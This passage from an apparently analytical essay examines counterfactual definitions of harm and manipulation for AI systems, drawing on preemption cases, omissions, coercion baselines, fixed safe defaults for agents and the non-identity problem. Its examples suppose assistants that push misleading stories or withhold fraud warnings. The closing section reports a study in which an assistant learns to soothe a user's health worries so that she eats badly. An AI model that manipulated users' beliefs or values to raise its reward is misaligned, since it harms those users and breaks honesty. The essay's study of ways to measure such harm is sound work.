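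A baseline that includes someone else's manipulation can therefore excuse an AI that manipulates its user. Such a baseline also penalized the AI that protected its user from the propagandist in the earlier example.

### Counting the harm that a group does

Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that the two shooters harm the victim together, and Neil Feit later developed the idea. In the version stated in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (Petersson 2018), a plurality of events harms someone if and only if it is the smallest plurality such that the person would have been better off had none of its events occurred. Carlson and colleagues note that without the word "smallest", irrelevant events could be included, and the two shots and a blackbird's singing would count as harming the victim together.

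Under this rule, the two assistants that both speak harm the user as a pair, with an influence of 7 points, though neither does so alone. The rule fits the preemption version more awkwardly, because the second assistant told no stories that could be included in the group of events. The group would have to combine the first assistant's stories with the second assistant being switched on, which makes a silent system part of the harm.

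With the ten copies, the smallest groups that make a difference have five members, and there are 252 of them. The full set of ten is not one of these groups, so by this rule it does no harm. Carlson and colleagues describe the same result for three shooters when any two shots would kill. Feit's rule for such cases also counts any group made up of smaller harmful groups, so under that rule the full set does harm.

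That addition leads to a contradiction. In Carlson and colleagues' example, someone with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. One pill would have cured the headache, but two also cause heartburn. Suppose their well-being is 2 with no pills, 10 with one and 8 with both. Each pill leaves them 2 worse off than if they had taken only the other, so on Feit's rule the pair harms them. But their well-being would have been 2 with neither pill, so if benefit mirrors harm, the pair also benefits them. Carlson and colleagues take it as a conceptual truth that nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person. They show that Feit's refinement, which combines only harms of equal size, has the same fault, as does a newer version by Magnus Jedenheim Edling.

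A designer can avoid the contradiction by reporting the numbers without Feit's extra rule. Adding either pill to the other changes well-being by −2, and the two together change it by +6. These figures are consistent, but they don't determine how much blame each part of a group deserves.

Petersson objects that the pair of assistants makes no difference either. Their stories overdetermine the shift only because each assistant would have spoken whatever the other did. So if they had not both spoken, one of them still would have, and the user would still be at 55. The 7-point difference comes from supposing that neither spoke, which is different from supposing that they did not both speak. Petersson thinks the plural account is attractive partly because people treat these suppositions as the same.

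In a causal model, a designer can remove the ambiguity by setting both assistants to silent, which gives a definite figure of 7. Petersson's point still applies, because 7 is the effect of a specified intervention, while a prediction of what would have happened without the pair would be 0.

Copies of one model differ from rival assistants because a single change to the model affects every copy. Petersson draws a related distinction between independent events and the acts of two accomplices, neither of whom would have acted without the other. Switching off one copy leaves nine running, but retraining the model to stop pushing misleading stories would change all ten. So by the plain comparison, the company's decision to release this version instead of the retrained one has an influence of 7 points. The definition does not need to change if it applies to that decision instead of to each running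 copy.

### Holding the backup to what it actually did

Work on actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, offers a way to judge the first assistant by itself. Beckers and colleagues build their definition of harm on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in a version that Halpern later modified. In their contrastive form, X = x rather than X = x′ causes outcome φ rather than φ′ if three conditions hold:

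1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. For some set W of other variables, φ′ would have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary counterfactual test. The difference comes from being allowed to hold other facts fixed.

In the preemption version, let F be 1 if the first assistant speaks and S be 1 if the second does. The equations are F = 1 and S = 1 − F, and the user's support is 55 if either variable is 1 and 48 otherwise. The second assistant was actually silent, so we put S in W and hold it at 0. Setting F to 0 then gives a support of 48. The first assistant's speaking rather than staying silent therefore caused the user's support to be 55 rather than 48. If the default utility is the user's utility at a support of 48, speaking also harmed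 the user.

A later backup requires a more detailed model. Suppose both assistants send their stories, but the first set persuades the user before they open the second. S is now actually 1, so holding it fixed leaves the user at 55. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. They add a variable for whether the cannonball killed Batman. It did not, so the variable is held at 0, and Batman then lives if there is no heart attack. The equivalent variable for the user is whether the second set of stories persuaded them. To set its value, the designer would need to know when the user read each set and when they changed their mind.

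For overdetermination, the definition gives much the same result as plural harm. Silencing one assistant while the other keeps speaking leaves the user at 55, but silencing both leaves the user at 48, so the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. Among the ten copies, any five form a cause, so there are again 252 causes.

#### When the backup is worse

Suppose the second assistant would have moved the user's support to 60. The first assistant still harmed the user, because it caused a support of 55 rather than 48. But this is not what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm, because the user would have ended up worse off without the first assistant.

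They apply the distinction to a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring the car's driver. The driver's utility is 0.5 after hitting the fence, 0 after hitting the vehicle and 1 with no injury. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle, the driver would have been unhurt had the car not steered into the fence, so the car caused harm. The harm was not strict, because the car would in fact have hit the vehicle if it had not steered into the fence, and that crash would have been worse. But the driver claims that an alert would have given them time to avoid both. If the model includes alerting the driver as a third option, and the driver is right, the harm is strict. The manufacturer and the driver disagree about which options belong in the model, and the definition doesn't determine which of them is right.

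#### Finding too many causes

Being free to choose which facts to hold fixed can also make something count as a cause when it doesn't seem to be one. Suppose a router sends the user to copy A instead of copy B, and either copy would push the same stories. Copy B was silent in the actual case. If we hold that fixed in the comparison, a user sent to B hears no stories and remains at 48. The router's choice of copy A therefore counts as a cause of the shift, even though choosing between identical copies is hardly manipulation.

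Beckers and colleagues acknowledge this kind of difficulty in a case where an officer's order determines which of two soldiers kills a victim. They note that researchers often respond by adding norms to the definition of causation. Such norms might treat the router's choice as normal and the stories as abnormal, but then the test for causation would include part of the standard of conduct.

### Comparing with an agent that does nothing

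Sometimes the backup cause is the same agent. In a much-discussed case, Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher called Phil, but would have dismembered him if not for some training in anger management. The usual comparative account implies that the choking did not harm Phil. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* proposes comparing the choking with Knight doing nothing at all, which would have left Phil unhurt.

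This inaction baseline prevents a system's own worse tendencies from excusing what it does. If a news assistant would otherwise have run a stronger campaign that took the user to 60, stopping at 55 looks like a 5-point improvement, but compared with silence it is a 7-point influence. In *Actualism and Joint Harm*, Thieme (2025) asks more generally whether to hold fixed what else an agent would freely choose to do, and argues for an account of harm that does not.

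Immerman's account doesn't help when the backup belongs to someone else. In one of the paper's cases, a gangster kills a politician whom a rival would have killed if the gangster had done nothing, so the killing counts as harmless. The first news assistant likewise scores 0 when a rival is in reserve. Immerman defends the result by comparing it with a failed rescue, in which someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car and into the path of another. Few people would say the rescuer harmed the pedestrian, who would have died anyway.

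When several agents act together, Immerman asks what would have happened if none of them had acted. For example, one murderer drugs a witness and another stabs the witness. Each murderer makes the death less painful than the other's action alone would have, but the witness would have lived if neither had acted, so the set of actions is harmful. The same comparison gives 7 points for two assistants that both speak. Immerman leaves open whether each action in a harmful set is itself harmful and how to divide the harm between them.

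#### An agent that does two things at once

Johansson and Risberg (2025) argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the account fails even with one agent. In their example, Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing, so the account implies that the song was harmful.

Suppose an assistant's misleading stories raise a user's support from 48 to 58, and a correction it attaches lowers support to 55. If the baseline is the assistant doing nothing, the correction counts as harmful, because support ends up 7 points higher than it would have been. But removing only the correction would have left support at 58, which shows that the correction helped.

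Johansson and Risberg test several revisions. One compares what happens if the agent does only the action in question with what happens if it does nothing, which gives the right result for the song. But suppose someone injects a person with two chemicals that together cause enormous pleasure, though either alone would cause enormous pain. By the revised test, each injection was harmful, although the person felt only pleasure. Another revision judges the agent's total effect on a person. Johansson and Risberg consider this much less interesting, because the debate is about which events harm people. For a designer who has to approve or reject a whole assistant, the total effect may be what matters, though it won't show which feature to remove.

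Johansson and Risberg once objected to Immerman's account with a case involving a backup attacker. Phil asks Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have walked into the wrong building, where Knight's equally aggressive brother would have choked him. Immerman's account implies that Knight did not harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg now think this implication can be defended, because Phil was already on the way to being choked.

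### Grouping an agent's options

Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, traces the trouble to comparing each act with what would have replaced it. Thieme instead divides the outcomes open to an agent into those more like the best available outcome for the affected person and those more like the worst. The two acts corresponding to these groups form the "coarse alternative set". An act harms the person if doing it entails doing the worse of the two.

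In one case, Jill punches Jack and ruins his film career, but she would otherwise have shot him dead. Leaving Jack alone falls in one group, and punching and shooting fall in the other. Punching entails "punching or shooting", so the punch harms Jack, even though shooting him would have been worse.

The account also covers overdetermination by a single agent. In one example, Al Capone shoots a rival while stepping on a detonator, and either act alone would have killed the rival. Doing at least one of these acts is a worse option than doing neither. Shooting entails that worse option, so the shooting by itself harms the rival. Neither plural harm nor the actual-causation definition could establish this. By the same reasoning, if one company ran both news assistants and used them both, each use would count as a harm.

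The result changes if separate companies run the assistants. Thieme applies the account only to acts by a single agent and leaves groups for later work. Taken alone, the first assistant's act counts as neutral because the second will move the user to 55 anyway. The ten copies are also a problem, even if one company controls them all. Running one copy doesn't entail running six, so running one is not a harm, although running six or more is.

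The list of options can also change the result. Suppose an assistant can stay silent, mislead the user mildly or mislead them strongly, leaving support at 48, 55 or 60. If only the distance between outcomes matters, the mild option is compared with the strong one, because 55 is closer to 60 than to 48, and it counts as harmful. If the strong option would have taken the user to 70 instead, the mild option is compared with silence and counts as a benefit.

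Thieme's idea of similarity includes factors besides distance, such as whether a person's life is getting better or worse. But Thieme accepts a similar result for an investor who takes a slight loss when two other investments would have been ruinous. The choice counts as a benefit even though keeping the original investments would have been better. A designer who adopted this account would have to ensure that a system's ordinary conduct isn't judged more favorably because the system could have done something more destructive.

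### Comparing with how the person was before

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, holds that an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. This definition doesn't depend on how well off they would otherwise have been. If being at 55 is worse for the user than starting at 40, and the first assistant caused the change, then the first assistant harmed them whether or not a second was waiting.

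The account depends mostly on the word "caused". Zhou does not adopt a theory of causation and relies on common-sense judgments about cases. A designer who wanted a program to apply the account would have to add a theory, such as the Halpern–Pearl definition, and would then face that theory's difficulties with overdetermination and with the router.

A starting-state baseline also misses lost improvements. Suppose an article would have corrected a user's false belief and left them better off, but an assistant hid it. The user is no worse off than before, so under this baseline, hiding the article did no harm.

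### Whether to repair the comparison at all

Immerman quotes an earlier article in which Johansson and Risberg examined several other repairs and rejected them all. They concluded that preemption keeps causing trouble even for theories modified to avoid it, which suggests giving up the counterfactual account. As they recognize, this argument generalizes from past failures, so it doesn't prove that the next repair must fail. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg propose defining harm as a negative influence on well-being instead. A designer who used this definition would still have to measure influence when several systems act at once.

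Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, argues that correcting the verdicts would not be enough. The cases also raise a problem about grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as a crowd exists because of the people in it. In Thieme's view, no version of the counterfactual account adequately handles how harm and benefit depend on grounding. If so, a definition could give the right answer about both assistants and still misidentify what makes their conduct harmful.

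In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh raises a broader objection: in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that they would not. If so, counterfactual definitions fail in ordinary cases too, and preemption is a minor worry. The objection is less damaging to a definition that uses probabilities, such as the 7(1 − p) above, but someone still has to justify the value of p.

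Robert Northcott defends the simple theory in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, which presents several new preemption cases where people's judgments agree with the theory and reports experiments that confirm this. Northcott attributes the conflicting judgments in other cases to how the stories are framed, though the experimental support for that explanation is preliminary. The theory must also be contrastive. The first assistant's speaking makes no difference compared with leaving the user to the second assistant, but a difference of 7 compared with both staying silent.

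Hitchcock, who does not accept the simple theory in general, suspects that no single coherent concept lies behind people's judgments about particular causes. If that is right, a designer has less reason to look for one number that matches all of those judgments. The first assistant's score of 0 correctly predicts that removing that assistant alone would not help the user, and the only mistake is to conclude from this that the assistant is not responsible.

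### What a designer could compute

The repairs differ in what they require a designer to know about other systems.

| Method | Information about the other systems | How a designer could get a result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | What they would do without this action | Withhold the action from some users |
| Plural harm | How the user would respond with each group silent | Silence the groups, or simulate them |
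| Actual causation | What they actually did, and how their actions affect the user | Combine activity logs with a small causal model |
| Worse than nothing | What they would do if this agent did nothing | Switch off the agent for some users |
| Question-centred | How they would react to each of this agent's options | Simulate a short list of options |
| Historical baseline | Whatever the chosen theory of causation requires | Combine the user's starting state with a causal model |

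A company could measure the 7 points directly in the case of the ten copies, because it can silence all of them. It can't silence a rival's assistant, so it would need a model of the user to estimate the points in the case of the two assistants. The actual-causation test has a practical advantage in the preemption version because the designer doesn't need to know what the second assistant planned to do, only that it was silent and how the user would have fared if both assistants had been silent.

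The search for groups and facts to hold fixed is manageable in small cases. With ten speakers, each can be part of the proposed cause, held at its actual value, or left free to respond, which gives 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations. The search would be impossible with a thousand different systems, but not with a thousand identical copies, because the designer only has to vary how many are silent.

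## Deciding whether doing nothing is the right default

Many of the definitions so far compare an agent with one that does nothing. That comparison helps little when the complaint is that the agent did nothing. Philosophers discuss this problem using Ben Bradley's golf-club case, mentioned earlier in connection with default utilities. In the full version, Batman buys the clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. The comparative account implies that Batman harmed Robin. Bradley rejects this because he thinks merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

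### An assistant that stays silent about a fraud

Suppose an assistant that reads a user's messages sees that the user is about to send $1,000 to a scammer. If it stays silent, the user pays. A brief warning would stop the payment 60% of the time, and a full explanation of the fraud would stop it 90% of the time.

| What the assistant does | Expected loss | Compared with silence | Compared with the best option |
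|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | $1,000 | No difference | $900 worse |
| Gives a brief warning | $400 | $600 better | $300 worse |
| Explains the fraud | $100 | $900 better | No difference |

A definition that measures manipulation against an inaction baseline can never count an AI's silence as manipulation, because silence is the baseline and so always scores zero. This holds even if a scammer paid the developer to suppress the AI's warning about the scam.

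If the baseline is the best available act, anything less counts as a harm. The brief warning saves the user $600 on average but counts as a $300 harm. The harm also grows with the assistant's abilities. If an update lets the assistant block the payment, the full explanation becomes a $100 harm, although it helps the user as much as before.

Neither baseline distinguishes an assistant that says nothing from one that vouches for the scammer. The user was going to pay anyway, so they lose $1,000 in both cases.

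### Whether an omission can harm

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the comparative account by arguing that a mere failure to benefit someone is often not an event. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides not to. Without that decision, he might have stayed undecided or forgotten about it, so the decision need not have left Robin worse off. With the golf clubs, by contrast, Batman intended to hand them over and then changed his mind. Hanna accepts that this change of mind harmed Robin slightly. The Joker harmed Robin only by changing Batman's mind, so the change of mind must have been harmful too. Hanna thinks people resist this conclusion partly because they are quicker to call an act harmful when they think it wrong.

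By this test, an assistant harms the user if its fraud detector flags the message and a setting then suppresses the warning, because the warning would otherwise have appeared. If the developer never built a detector, there may be no event that counts as harming the user. A definition based on this distinction would give developers a reason not to look for fraud.

The size of the harm also depends on what the assistant would otherwise have done. If there was a 95% chance that it would have given the brief warning, its silence costs the user 0.95 × $600 = $570 on average. If the chance was only 10%, its silence costs $60. An unreliable assistant therefore does less harm by staying silent than a reliable one. Hanna similarly accepts that a person who keeps a gift for selfish reasons may not have done harm, because they probably wouldn't have given it anyway.

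Justin Klocksiem answers that Robin suffers a harm but Batman doesn't do harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) set out the principles behind this answer in *Doing Harm*. An agent does harm only if it is causally or morally responsible for a "final" harm, meaning one that is harmful apart from its effects. Causal responsibility requires a significant contribution to the chain of events that leads to the harm, and Batman was passive. Moral responsibility requires breaching a duty, and Batman had no duty to give Robin golf clubs. By these principles, the assistant that stays silent about the fraud does harm only if it had a duty to warn.

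That is an attractive result, but Carlson and colleagues find several faults in the principles. Someone who performs a kick kicks, and it would be similarly odd if someone could do something that is a harm without doing harm. Klocksiem also has to identify a final harm that Batman's decision produced. The only plausible candidate is an absence, such as Robin's not being as happy as the clubs would have made him. But if absences count as events, missing any benefit is a harm, so a person who receives $50 suffers a harm by not receiving $1,000.

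Their last objection is the most serious for a developer. Suppose Batman has two good sets of golf clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse set, when he would otherwise have given him the better one. On Klocksiem's principles, Batman does harm by giving Robin that set, but would not have done harm by keeping both. Similarly, an assistant with no duty to warn would do harm by giving a brief warning instead of a full explanation, but not by staying silent, so its developer could avoid doing harm by switching off all the warnings.

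In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson (2018) considers using the best available act as the baseline because of a case about darts. One board pays $1,000, a ring around it pays $1,200 but is too thin to aim at, and another board pays $100. Suppose a player who hits the $1,000 board would otherwise have hit the ring by luck, while a player who hits the $100 board would otherwise have missed everything. On the comparative account, winning $1,000 is a harm and winning $100 is a benefit, although nobody has a reason to aim for the $100 board.

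The Maximizing Account, as Carlson calls it, avoids this. Under it, an action harms someone if another action open to the agent would have left them better off, and otherwise benefits them. The player can't choose to hit the ring, so hitting the $1,000 board is a benefit and hitting the other is a harm. Carlson finds that the account doesn't fix the comparative view in general, because similar cases arise with events that nobody chooses, such as the fall of a coin. That gap may not matter much for judging an AI system's actions. The larger problem is that a helpful warning counts as a harm, as the table shows. The account ranks the three options correctly, but a designer who wants to prohibit harm can't prohibit every option except the best.

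Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, holds that an event harms someone only relative to a stated alternative, so the same event can harm a person relative to one alternative but not another. If the user would also have paid had the assistant never existed, the assistant's silence harms the user relative to a warning, but not relative to the assistant's never having existed. Once someone has fixed the alternative, whether the event harms the person is an objective question. The two columns of the table therefore don't contradict each other, but the designer still has to choose one.

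### Threats and offers

Philosophers who write about coercion have argued about a similar choice since 1969, when Robert Nozick asked what makes a proposal a threat instead of an offer. The usual method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to consider what happens if the recipient agrees and if they refuse, and compare the outcome they like less with a baseline. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. A robber who says he will shoot a victim unless they hand over their money is making a threat, because the victim would normally keep both their money and their life. A travel agent who wants payment for a holiday is making an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays.

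Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". These words can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two can differ. In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a disagreeable task.

Suppose the beating lowers the slave's well-being by 10 points and the task lowers it by 3. Refusing leaves the slave at −10. The slave would also be at −10 in the normal course of events, so refusing makes things no worse and the proposal is an offer by that baseline. In the morally required course of events, there would be no beating and the slave would be at 0. Refusing is 10 points worse than that, so the proposal is a threat by this second baseline.

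Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the baseline in which he is not beaten, so the owner is making a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) describes another of Nozick's cases, in which the same rule selects the other baseline. A drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands that the addict do a disagreeable task. Morally, the dealer should supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so the new demand is a threat.

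The recipient's preferences can't settle every case. Michael Gorr proposed making them decisive even when the normal and moral baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so an ordinary warning to work or lose their jobs would count as a coercive threat under his proposal.

The same question arises if an assistant announces that it will warn about fraud only for users who pay $5 a month.

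| Baseline | It has always warned for free | It has never warned |
|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | Threat | Offer |
| What ought to happen, if it has a duty to warn | Threat | Threat |
| What happens if the assistant does nothing | Offer | Offer |

The top row is too strict about ordinary price rises. Zimmerman reports Harry Frankfurt's point that if the baseline is what a seller normally does, every price rise becomes a threat. If the user can easily get another fraud checker, the new fee is unattractive but not a threat. The bottom row is too lenient because it treats an assistant that withholds a warning it owes the user the same as one that sells an optional extra.

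### Baselines that depend on duties

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* developed the best-known moralized baseline. On this account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often because the proposer would violate their rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This baseline gives the intended result for the slave and for an assistant with a duty to warn.

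Kiener reports in *Coercion* that critics object to accounts of coercion that use a moral baseline. They say these accounts are circular, make the concept of coercion redundant, and reverse the order of explanation. The same objections apply if we define manipulation as leaving someone with worse information than the system ought to. If a developer asks why it was wrong for the system to stay silent about a fraud, we can't answer that it was manipulation, because the definition already assumes the silence was wrong.

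Zimmerman illustrates the problem with the dispute over whether low wages are coercive. Critics of capitalism say that such wages are wrong because they are coercive. But if coercion depends on prior rights, people must settle whether the wages are just before they can say whether they are coercive, and calling them coercive then adds nothing to the argument. Zimmerman also quotes John Harris on a bystander who could easily save a drunkard lying face down in a puddle. The bystander has a duty to help because the drunkard will die otherwise, so the duty isn't what makes the death a consequence of the bystander's failure to act.

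Defenders of moralized accounts reply that neutral accounts can't distinguish between proposals that people intuitively judge differently. Kiener compares an employer who threatens to fire a worker for not doing their job with one who threatens to fire a worker for refusing sex. The worker would lose the job by refusing either employer, but only the demand for sex is illegitimate. One objection is that a police officer who tells someone to drop a gun or be shot seems to coerce them legitimately.

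The circularity is less of a problem if the duty comes from outside the definition. A contract or a law might require the assistant to report suspected fraud, and an auditor could then check whether its silence broke that requirement without first deciding whether the silence was manipulative. The redundancy objection still holds, because the auditor is really checking for a breach of the requirement, but it matters less to an auditor who only needs a test than to a philosopher who wants to explain what is wrong with manipulation.

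### What happens by default

Krakovna holds that a baseline should represent what happens by default, not what should happen. In the comments on her 2020 post, she compared doing nothing with never deploying the agent. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact. A commenter objected that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from not killing them. Krakovna suggested that the feeling comes partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would still arise without that word.

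The silent assistant had evidence of a fraud and could have shown a warning, but it didn't, and the user lost $1,000. That description uses no loaded verb, yet someone may still want to know whether the assistant's behavior is acceptable in a product that people use for protection. Krakovna's baseline isn't designed to answer that question.

In the same discussion, Alex Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen, then suggested a compromise in which a designer trains a "dumber" policy and uses its choice at each step as the baseline instead of doing nothing. In the red-light example, doing nothing sends the moving car into a pedestrian. A simple policy that had learned to drive normally would brake, so the AI would be penalized for running the light but not for braking. Likewise, if the simple policy had learned to flag obvious fraud, staying silent about it would count as a deviation.

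Turner said this would help encode "what should happen normally", a phrase with the same ambiguity as Nozick's. A policy trained on the slave owner's past conduct would beat the slave every morning. If most assistants in the training data ignored fraud, silence would again be the default. The method therefore works only if someone selects good examples, which requires the human judgment Krakovna wanted to avoid.

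### When people already rely on the system

Doing nothing is harder to define once people have adapted their behaviour to a system. Suppose an assistant has screened a user's messages for two years, and the user has stopped checking who sent them. While the assistant is running, 12% of attempted frauds succeed. The table shows the percentage that would succeed under different meanings of "doing nothing".

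| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Frauds that succeed | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever deployed it | 10% | 2 points worse |
| The company withdraws it and tells the user | 20% | 8 points better |
| It stops screening without telling the user | 60% | 48 points better |
| It skips one message and screens the rest | 70% | 58 points better |

The last figure is the highest because the user has learned to treat silence as a sign that a message is safe, so silence itself influences the user. If the user asks whether a message is genuine, the assistant has no neutral reply, because an empty answer, a refusal and an error message would each change what the user does next.

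The assistant also scores better in the lower rows if it has made the user more careless. Zimmerman describes a similar case in which an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island. The offer improves on the worker's present situation, but only because the employer has prevented anyone from building a boat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Zimmerman would compare the offer with the worker's situation without that interference. The same comparison for the assistant would use the top row, where the user never lost the habit of checking.

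Someone deciding whether to withdraw the assistant today needs the second row instead, because withdrawal won't immediately restore the user's old habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* record that Wertheimer also accepted more than one baseline and thought the choice should depend on what is at issue. This flexibility is reasonable, but it lets a company choose whichever row makes its product look best.

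### Defaults fixed in advance

One way to prevent this is to fix the default before anyone knows the result. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) does this in a proposal for insuring AI agents one action at a time. Each action that affects the outside world has a "minimal-authority safe default", which is the least committing action that serves the same intention. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, for paying an invoice it is preparing the payment for approval, and for deleting a database table it is recording the proposed change without making it.

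The agent pays a toll for the extra risk of acting instead of taking the default:

c(a) = ρ(L_a) − ρ(L_a⁰)

Here a is the action and a⁰ is its default. L_a and L_a⁰ are the final losses after each, assuming the agent follows the same policy afterwards, and ρ is a measure of risk. If c(a) is negative, the charge is zero.

Suppose an agent wants to pay a $1,000 invoice that has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, and ρ is the expected loss, so paying has a ρ of $300. If the default is for a person to review the prepared payment, and that person would catch two-thirds of frauds, the default has an expected loss of $100 and the toll is $200. An operator who could choose the default after seeing this toll might instead choose paying without checking the bank details, which has an expected loss of $400. The toll would then be −$100 and the charge zero. Chen's contract prevents this by specifying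 the default beforehand.

The agent also has a budget for tolls. Before each action, the system makes a cautious estimate of the toll and allows the action only if the remaining budget covers it. Otherwise it blocks the action, takes the default or asks a person. With a budget of $500 and accurate estimates, the agent could pay two such invoices but not a third.

Fixing the default doesn't make it a good one, because an operator could still negotiate a lenient default when signing the contract. Chen says the toll has no unique value until someone has also fixed the later policy, the risk measure, the models of the environment and the limits of what the contract covers. The scheme charges only for actions whose external effects differ from those of doing nothing, so it misses omissions, such as an assistant staying silent about a fraud.

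A designer could extend the idea by making the brief warning the fixed default whenever the assistant detects a likely fraud. Silence would then score $600 worse than the default, the brief warning would score zero, and the full explanation would score $300 better. This avoids both original problems, since silence can count against the assistant and a helpful warning isn't a harm. The rule would also need to specify what the assistant must check for, or the developer could avoid it by removing the detector.

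A fixed default can also become outdated. Saving an email as a draft is safe while the user checks the drafts folder every day. If the user starts to assume that the assistant sends everything, saving a draft could make them miss a deadline. The contract therefore needs scheduled reviews, and any new default should apply only to actions taken after the change.

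## Handling cases where the action changes who judges the outcome

Even with a default fixed in advance, someone has to judge which result is better. So far the judge has been the person affected, whose values were the same whatever the result. But some actions determine which people will exist, and others change what an existing person wants.

### A child who would not have existed

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Her child gets a poor start but has a life worth living. If the girl had waited several years, she could have given a child a better start, so most people think she should have waited. But that later child would have come from a different egg and been a different person.

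Suppose the child's lifetime well-being is 40 and the later child's would have been 70. The following argument implies that the girl did nothing wrong.

1. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse for someone who does or will exist.
2. If the girl had waited, this child would never have existed.
3. Having a life worth living is not worse for a person than never existing.
4. The girl's choice makes things worse for nobody else.
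5. Therefore, her choice was not wrong.

Each premise is plausible but the conclusion seems false, and philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The problem also arises for large policies. In another of Parfit's cases, a community uses up its natural resources and leaves later generations poorer. Its choice also changes who has children and when, so the people living in poverty two centuries later would probably not have existed if the community had conserved its resources.

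The comparative account of harm needs two figures for the same person. Here the child's figure is 40, but the 70 belongs to someone else. David Heyd argues that we can't compare a life with never existing at all, so the child has no second figure. If we use zero for never existing, the child is 40 points better off, and the girl's choice is a benefit under the account. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, lists this among five serious objections to the account and answers that the right comparison depends on context.

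### What could replace the missing figure

The main replies either find something else to compare with the child's 40 or accept that there is nothing.

| Reply | Comparison for the child's 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List of bad conditions | None | Harm if the child suffers any of them |
| Minimum standard, set at 50 | 50 | Harm |
| Comparison by role | 70, for "the girl's first child" | 30 points worse |
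| Total well-being | 70, for whoever exists | 30 points worse |
| Nobody is harmed | None, or zero | No harm and no wrong |

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman defend non-comparative accounts of harm, in which an act can harm someone without making them worse off. In Shiffrin's example, a gold bar dropped as a gift hits someone on the head. They are richer overall, but the blow still harms them. Harman counts an act as harmful if it causes a bad state such as pain, disease or disability. Others count an act as harmful if it causes someone to fall below a minimum quality of life.

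These accounts need no counterfactual baseline, but someone has to write the list or set the minimum. They also blur the distinction between a surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save their life and an attacker who opens someone's chest for no reason, because both cause a bad state. The obvious way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if each had not acted.

Caspar Hare compares people by role. "The girl's first child" has a well-being of 40 if she has a child now and would have had 70 if she had waited, although the phrase refers to a different child in each case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Parfit objected that no familiar moral principle leads from this fact to the conclusion that she acted wrongly. Comparison by role can also mislead anyone who measures a product's effect on "the average user". If half the users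 have a well-being of 40 and half have 70, the average is 55. If the unhappy half leave, the average rises to 70 without anyone becoming better off.

Impersonal principles ignore who has the well-being. If waiting would have produced twins with 35 each, their total of 70 would still make waiting better, although the girl's first child would have 5 points less. But adding up well-being can favour a huge population with lives barely worth living over a smaller, flourishing one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, proposed considering both how much an outcome benefits people together and how much it benefits each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can properly test such mixed theories until their proponents explain how to balance the two.

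David Boonin accepts the argument's conclusion. He thinks people resist it because low well-being usually means that someone has been made worse off, and they forget that these cases are different. But many philosophers keep the difference in mind and still think using up the resources is wrong.

James Woodward's reply doesn't depend on how well anyone fares. Suppose an airline agent refuses to sell someone a ticket because of their race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saves the customer's life but still violates their rights. Parfit questioned whether this reply works for the child, who may be glad to be alive and so waive any right not to be born into such a life.

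### When the person survives but their values change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health increases that satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

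As in Parfit's case, the approval depends on the act. Without the assistant's influence, there would be no contented Alice to approve of it, just as the child who is glad to have been born would not exist if the girl had waited. In both cases, the person's later approval does little to justify the act.

The analogy fails because Alice existed beforehand. She had views about both outcomes and could have consented to the influence or refused it. The child had no earlier views, and the comparison is missing a score. Alice's views before and after the influence give two conflicting sets of scores. Some facts about her, such as her blood pressure, also allow an ordinary comparison, whatever she now thinks of them.

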